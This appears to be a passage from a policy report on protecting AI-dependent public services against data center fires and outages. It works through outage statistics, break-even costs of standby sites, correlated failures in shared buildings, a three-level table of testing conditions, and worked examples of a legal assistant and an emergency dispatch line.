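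Uptime's surveys suggest that outages are becoming less common. In 2020, 74% of operators reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years. That share fell every year, to 50% in 2025. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) reports that it has now dropped below half, though more of the outages cost over $100,000. The total number of outages could still be rising if there are more data centers. However, a short interruption and a burned building count equally in these figures. In 2025, about one operator in 20 had suffered an outage it considered serious or severe in the past three years. Donnellan and colleagues also report a gradual rise in major fires, to which lithium batteries clearly contribute, but they note that rapid construction may explain part of the rise.

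Serious data center fires happen somewhere every year, which is all the premise requires. The evidence doesn't show that an individual building has become more likely to burn. If there were 10,000 data centers in the world, two destructive fires a year would give each site a 1 in 5,000 chance of one that year, and ten would give it a 1 in 1,000 chance. These rough rates leave out acts of war, such as the drone attacks that damaged three data centers in the Gulf within two days. They may also be a poor guide to buildings designed for AI. Donnellan and colleagues write that operators put up some large training sites quickly, with relatively little protection against failure, and that nobody yet understands well how often such sites fail.

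### Clouds and the server rooms they replace

Supporters of cloud computing can argue that moving to a large provider already makes a public service safer. An agency's own server room may have old batteries, one engineer and no second site. In 2025, cloud and internet companies accounted for a smaller share of publicly reported outages than their average share since 2020. Donnellan and colleagues attribute this to investment in systems that spread work over several locations.

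They don't compare clouds with the government systems that clouds replace, but the objection is probably right that clouds have fewer outages. That is a good reason to move to a well-run provider, but not to rely on a single site there, because the lower outage rate comes partly from using several sites. Clouds also put more services in each building, which widens what Donnellan and colleagues call the "blast zone" of a failure. After the move, an agency could therefore have fewer outages but still face a longer one that affects every other agency in the building at the same time.

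### Why the timing matters

Protection tends to be easier to arrange before a service depends on AI. A supplier that wants the contract will accept terms that it might refuse two years later. The caseworkers who can judge a claim by hand are still on staff, so the agency doesn't have to hire and train new ones. Engineers can disconnect a data center for an exercise without stopping anyone's payments. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that problems in AI models are difficult to fix after deployment because the repairs disrupt operations.

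Agencies also find it easy to postpone protection once a service is running. In Daejeon, one agency was still waiting for its standby system when the fire broke out. That case supports requiring protection beforehand, but nobody seems to have compared the cost of the same protection before and after a service comes to depend on AI.

The main objection to acting early is that an agency knows least about a service at the start. If it buys spare accelerators in the first year, it may own the wrong chips by the third. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act too soon may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. An agency can reduce the problem by starting with the measures it is least likely to regret. From the first day, it can map what the service needs, negotiate the contract and keep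 its experienced staff. It can wait to buy the hardware until shortly before it removes the old way of working.

Delay also has victims. Suppose the housing agency's AI shortens the wait for each of 10,000 claims a day by five days, and the agency holds back the launch for six months, or about 125 working days, while it builds a standby:

125 × 10,000 × 5 = 6.25 million days of extra waiting

Now suppose it launches at once without a standby. Its data center has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year, so 1 in 2,000 in six months. A fire would delay 500,000 claims by 100 days each:

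0.0005 × 500,000 × 100 = 25,000 days of extra waiting on average

Holding back the launch does 250 times as much harm as the fire risk it avoids. The agency should launch even if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten.

But the agency can launch the AI without depending on it. During those six months, it can run the AI while keeping enough caseworkers and the telephone line to do the urgent work without it. Tenants would get their answers sooner, and a fire would harm them far less. The agency should have to meet the conditions before it cuts the caseworkers, closes the line or accepts more claims than people could handle. Waiting postpones the agency's own savings. If it would otherwise cut 100 posts at €50,000 a year each, a six-month delay costs €2.5 million, which gives it a good reason to finish the tests.

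Some services have no older system to fall back on. Korea's flood network, for example, now warns drivers about places that nobody monitored before. In those places, a network unprotected against physical failure is better than no warning, so the government was right not to wait. It should still tell people what the warnings can't guarantee, and it should keep older sirens and patrols until the network has passed its tests.

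### A break-even example

An agency should buy a standby if the harm it prevents in an average year is worth more than it costs. For the housing service, the assumptions are:

- The standby costs €1 million a year.
- Without it, the loss of the data center stops the service for 60 days. With it, the service is back after one day.
- A day's delay to one claim does €50 of harm, through late fees, borrowing and worry.
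- The agency receives 10,000 claims a day and can't process any of them without the AI.

The simplest method multiplies 10,000 claims by €50 and puts the harm at €500,000 for every day of the outage. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the site, the standby is worth:

0.001 × 59 days × €500,000 = €29,500 a year

By that calculation, the standby costs more than thirty times what it is worth. It would break even only if an outage did about €17 million of harm a day.

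The simple method leaves out the backlog, however. Another 10,000 claims join it every day, so by the sixtieth day 600,000 tenants are waiting, and each of them loses another €50. The total harm is:

€500,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = €500,000 × 1,830 = €915 million

Subtracting the one day that the service would be down anyway and multiplying by the chance of losing the site gives a very different result:

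| Yearly chance of losing the site | Value of the standby if every day does the same harm | Value if waiting claims pile up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | €5,900 | €183,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €29,500 | €915,000 |
| 1 in 200 | €147,500 | €4.6 million |

The standby almost pays for itself at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and would easily do so at 1 in 200, which might be a reasonable estimate for a country near a war. In the safest case the standby isn't worth buying, but the agency could still spend up to €183,000 a year on cheaper protection, such as a copy in another city and regular practice for its caseworkers.

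Most of the assumptions are debatable. If caseworkers can do the urgent claims by hand, the harm falls sharply, and so does the value of a standby. A standby that works only half the time is worth half as much. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the queue that remains after day 60, and it counts the sixtieth day of waiting as no worse than the first, though a tenant may have lost her home by then. An agency should redo the calculation with its own numbers to see which of them change the decision, and it should include the losses of the people it serves. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, one in five recent outages had cost the organization more than $1 million, but that figure covers the organization's direct, opportunity and reputation costs, and presumably not what a tenant loses.

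### When many services fail at once

Suppose fifty services, each doing €500,000 of harm for every day it is down, run in fifty separate buildings. To keep the comparison simple, the harm per day stays constant. If one building burns, the government's best engineers all work on that one service, a cloud company has spare servers, and the service is back in five days. A standby that cuts this to one day would save, for all fifty services together:

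50 × 0.001 × 4 × €500,000 = €100,000 a year

Now put all fifty in the same building. After a fire, they compete for the same engineers and replacement servers, so the average outage lasts 60 days. Each day also does more harm, because people can't turn to another service instead. The tenant whose claim is stuck might normally email her caseworker or download an old certificate from the government portal, but these are down too. If this doubles the harm per day, standbys for the fifty services are worth:

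50 × 0.001 × 59 × €1,000,000 = €2.95 million a year

The chance of a fire at each service's site is the same in both cases, but the protection is worth almost thirty times as much. The difference comes entirely from how the services affect one another when they fail together.

An agency that makes the calculation alone will miss much of this, because it counts the harm to its own users but not the delay that its recovery causes the other 49 services. Whoever is responsible for the whole building, such as the ministry that runs it, has to do the calculation for all the services together.

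### What else the money could do

A second site can also cause failures, as Workday's disaster recovery environment did. Donnellan and colleagues found that spreading work over several locations reduces the effect of losing one site, but adds complexity and can hide new weaknesses. Backup equipment can cause failures too. Uninterruptible power supplies are meant to prevent outages, but 39% of operators with major power-related outages named their failure among the most common causes, a higher share than for any other kind of equipment.

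For a minor service, a second live site can therefore cause more downtime than it prevents. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a fire causes a 95-day outage, protecting against it saves about 2.3 hours a year on average. If faults in the link between the sites stop the service for three hours a year, the agency has spent money on a second site and increased its expected downtime. The second site may still make sense for a service that people can do without for three hours but not for three months. A meeting-summary tool is not such a service and should have a plain backup instead.

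The hardest objection concerns lives. Suppose an emergency line uses a model to find callers' addresses, and three more people die for each day that dispatchers have to work without it. A second site for the model costs €2 million a year and prevents a ten-day outage that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening:

0.001 × 10 × 3 = 0.03 deaths prevented a year, or about €67 million per death

One objection is that a government could save far more people by spending that money on ambulances or vaccines. The objection would be right if fire were the only danger.

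If the second site also prevents ten hours of smaller failures each year, it prevents another 1.25 deaths, and the cost falls to about €1.6 million per death prevented. Rich countries commonly accept roughly that cost for road safety. The case for a second site therefore rests mostly on frequent small failures, even though a large fire is usually what persuades a government to pay for one. Before buying the site, the government should find out whether it could train dispatchers to manage without the model, because that could save the same lives for less money.

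### Conditions for three levels of service

The calculations support strict conditions for a few services and very light ones for most. Three levels are probably enough:

- **Convenience:** people can do without the AI for weeks.
- **Essential:** within days, people start to lose money, housing or legal rights.
- **Life-critical:** within hours, people may die or suffer serious injury.

Each public service has a level, which also applies to every part the service can't work without. The table lists the proof an agency should have to show at each level.

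| Condition | Convenience | Essential | Life-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | A one-page list of the parts and their addresses | A full map, checked against real network traffic every six months | The same, checked again after every major change |
| Copy beyond the reach of the same hazard | A weekly backup at another site, restored once as a test | A nightly backup out of reach of any fire, flood or likely attack at the first site, restored every six months | A continuous replica as well as the backup, both tested every three months |
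| Timed site-loss exercise | None | Yearly, finished within the recovery time objective | Twice a year with the busiest hour's load, once without notice |
| Reserved capacity | None | A signed contract for enough accelerators elsewhere to do the urgent work | Accelerators already running elsewhere, enough for the busiest hour |
| Tested substitute | None | A second model, with its error rate on old cases | A second vendor's model, checked every day on a sample of live work |
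| Staffed fallback drill | A notice telling users where else to go | One day a year without the AI, with every urgent case finished | Every shift, every three months, including the busiest hour |
| If a test fails | A repair before the next yearly review | No staff cuts or new uses until a retest succeeds | Extra staff the same day, and the AI only as an assistant until a retest succeeds |

The test intervals are a judgment call, and no study has shown that testing every six months is better than testing every nine. An agency should keep its dependency map secret, because an attacker could use it to choose which buildings to hit. The public only needs to know which tests the service took and whether it passed.

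How far away the copy has to be depends on the hazard. The agency should therefore list the hazards it has planned for and those it has accepted, so that a minister who signs the plan knows what it leaves out.

Exercises and drills take up much of the table because they cost little compared with hardware and reveal mistakes that hardware can't fix. Donnellan and colleagues report that 87% of operators with a recent outage told Uptime in 2025 that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. People tend to overestimate in hindsight what they could have prevented, but even a much lower figure would support testing first.

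Any such table will become outdated. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so the threshold may no longer cover the models it was meant for. A rule that specifies a number of accelerators or a type of battery could become outdated in the same way. Most of the conditions above therefore describe a result, such as restoring the service elsewhere within the deadline. A result can become outdated too, for example if a deadline that was generous in 2026 is too long in 2030. A government could let the table expire after three years unless officials review and renew it.

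### When a test fails

The rule for what happens after a failed test matters most, because without it the agency can ignore the other conditions. When a test fails, the agency will usually have a contract to honor, a budget based on the expected savings and a minister who has announced the service. If it can decide what the failure means, it will probably call the problem minor. The consequence of failing should therefore be in writing before the first test, and somebody outside the agency, such as the state auditor, should choose the date and judge the result.

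The consequence of failing a test also has to be one the government will carry out. Switching off an essential service because it failed would cause the outage the test was meant to prevent. A freeze on staff cuts and new uses of AI is milder, and it stops the agency from becoming more dependent on AI while the fault remains. At the life-critical level, people are already at risk, so the agency also has to bring in extra staff on the day of the failure.

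A very short deadline for repairs could itself cause damage. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from former security officials and others that pressure to fix software flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. The warning concerned security flaws, but a rushed change to a failover system carries the same danger. Ninety days for a retest would suit most faults, with the freeze or the extra staff in place until the retest.

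An agency that loses its planned savings after every failed test will look for easy tests. The auditor can reduce this temptation by being more lenient about faults the agency finds and reports itself than about faults an outside tester finds. An agency that reports its own fault could keep its existing plans if it repairs the fault and passes a retest within the ninety days.

### A legal assistant and an emergency line

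Korea's AI legal assistant for civil servants belongs at the convenience level, because officials could manage without it for three weeks. The agency would need a one-page list showing that the assistant depends on the shared platform in Daegu, a search database and the officials' login. The agency would also keep a weekly copy of the database and the prompts in another city, and test that copy by restoring it once. A notice on the login page would give the address of the ordinary statute database, ideally one hosted outside Daegu.

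This might take an official a few days a year. The agency should not buy spare accelerators or a second live site, which would cost far more than the delay they prevent and could add faults of their own. But it should review each year how officials use the assistant. If an office starts to issue permits within a legal deadline it can't meet by hand, the assistant has become part of an essential service, and the office has to meet the conditions in the second column before it reduces its legal staff.

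The emergency line is life-critical. Suppose it takes 600 calls in its busiest hour and the model saves 30 seconds on each by finding the address:

600 × 30 seconds = 18,000 seconds, or 5 hours of dispatchers' time

Without the model, the line needs five more dispatchers in that hour. Filling five extra posts day and night takes about 25 people, who cost €1.25 million a year at €50,000 each. If the government employs them and the drills show that every shift can find addresses quickly enough by ear, losing the model is only an inconvenience. The model then doesn't need a second site, though the telephone line still does.

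The line has to meet every condition in the last column before the government can do without the 25 dispatchers. The map has to include the telephone network, the address database, the model and the service that controls access to it. A second site has to run the model with enough accelerators for 600 calls an hour. A second vendor's model has to process a sample of the same calls each day so that the agency can compare the addresses from the two models.

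The auditor then begins the exercise on a Friday evening by declaring the main data center lost. Dispatchers keep taking real calls, with the 25 extra colleagues still on duty. The telephone line is back at the second site after 12 minutes. The model starts there after 20 minutes but can't process requests, because its access service runs only in the main data center. It still isn't working after an hour, the deadline for a service of this grade, so the auditor records a failure and the engineers reconnect the main data center.

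No caller has been harmed, because the dispatchers took the addresses by listening to the callers. The government keeps all 25 dispatchers while engineers install a second copy of the access service, and the auditor repeats the exercise within ninety days. If the government had cut dispatcher posts before the exercise, the line would have been five dispatchers short in its busiest hour, and the fault might have been discovered only during a real fire.
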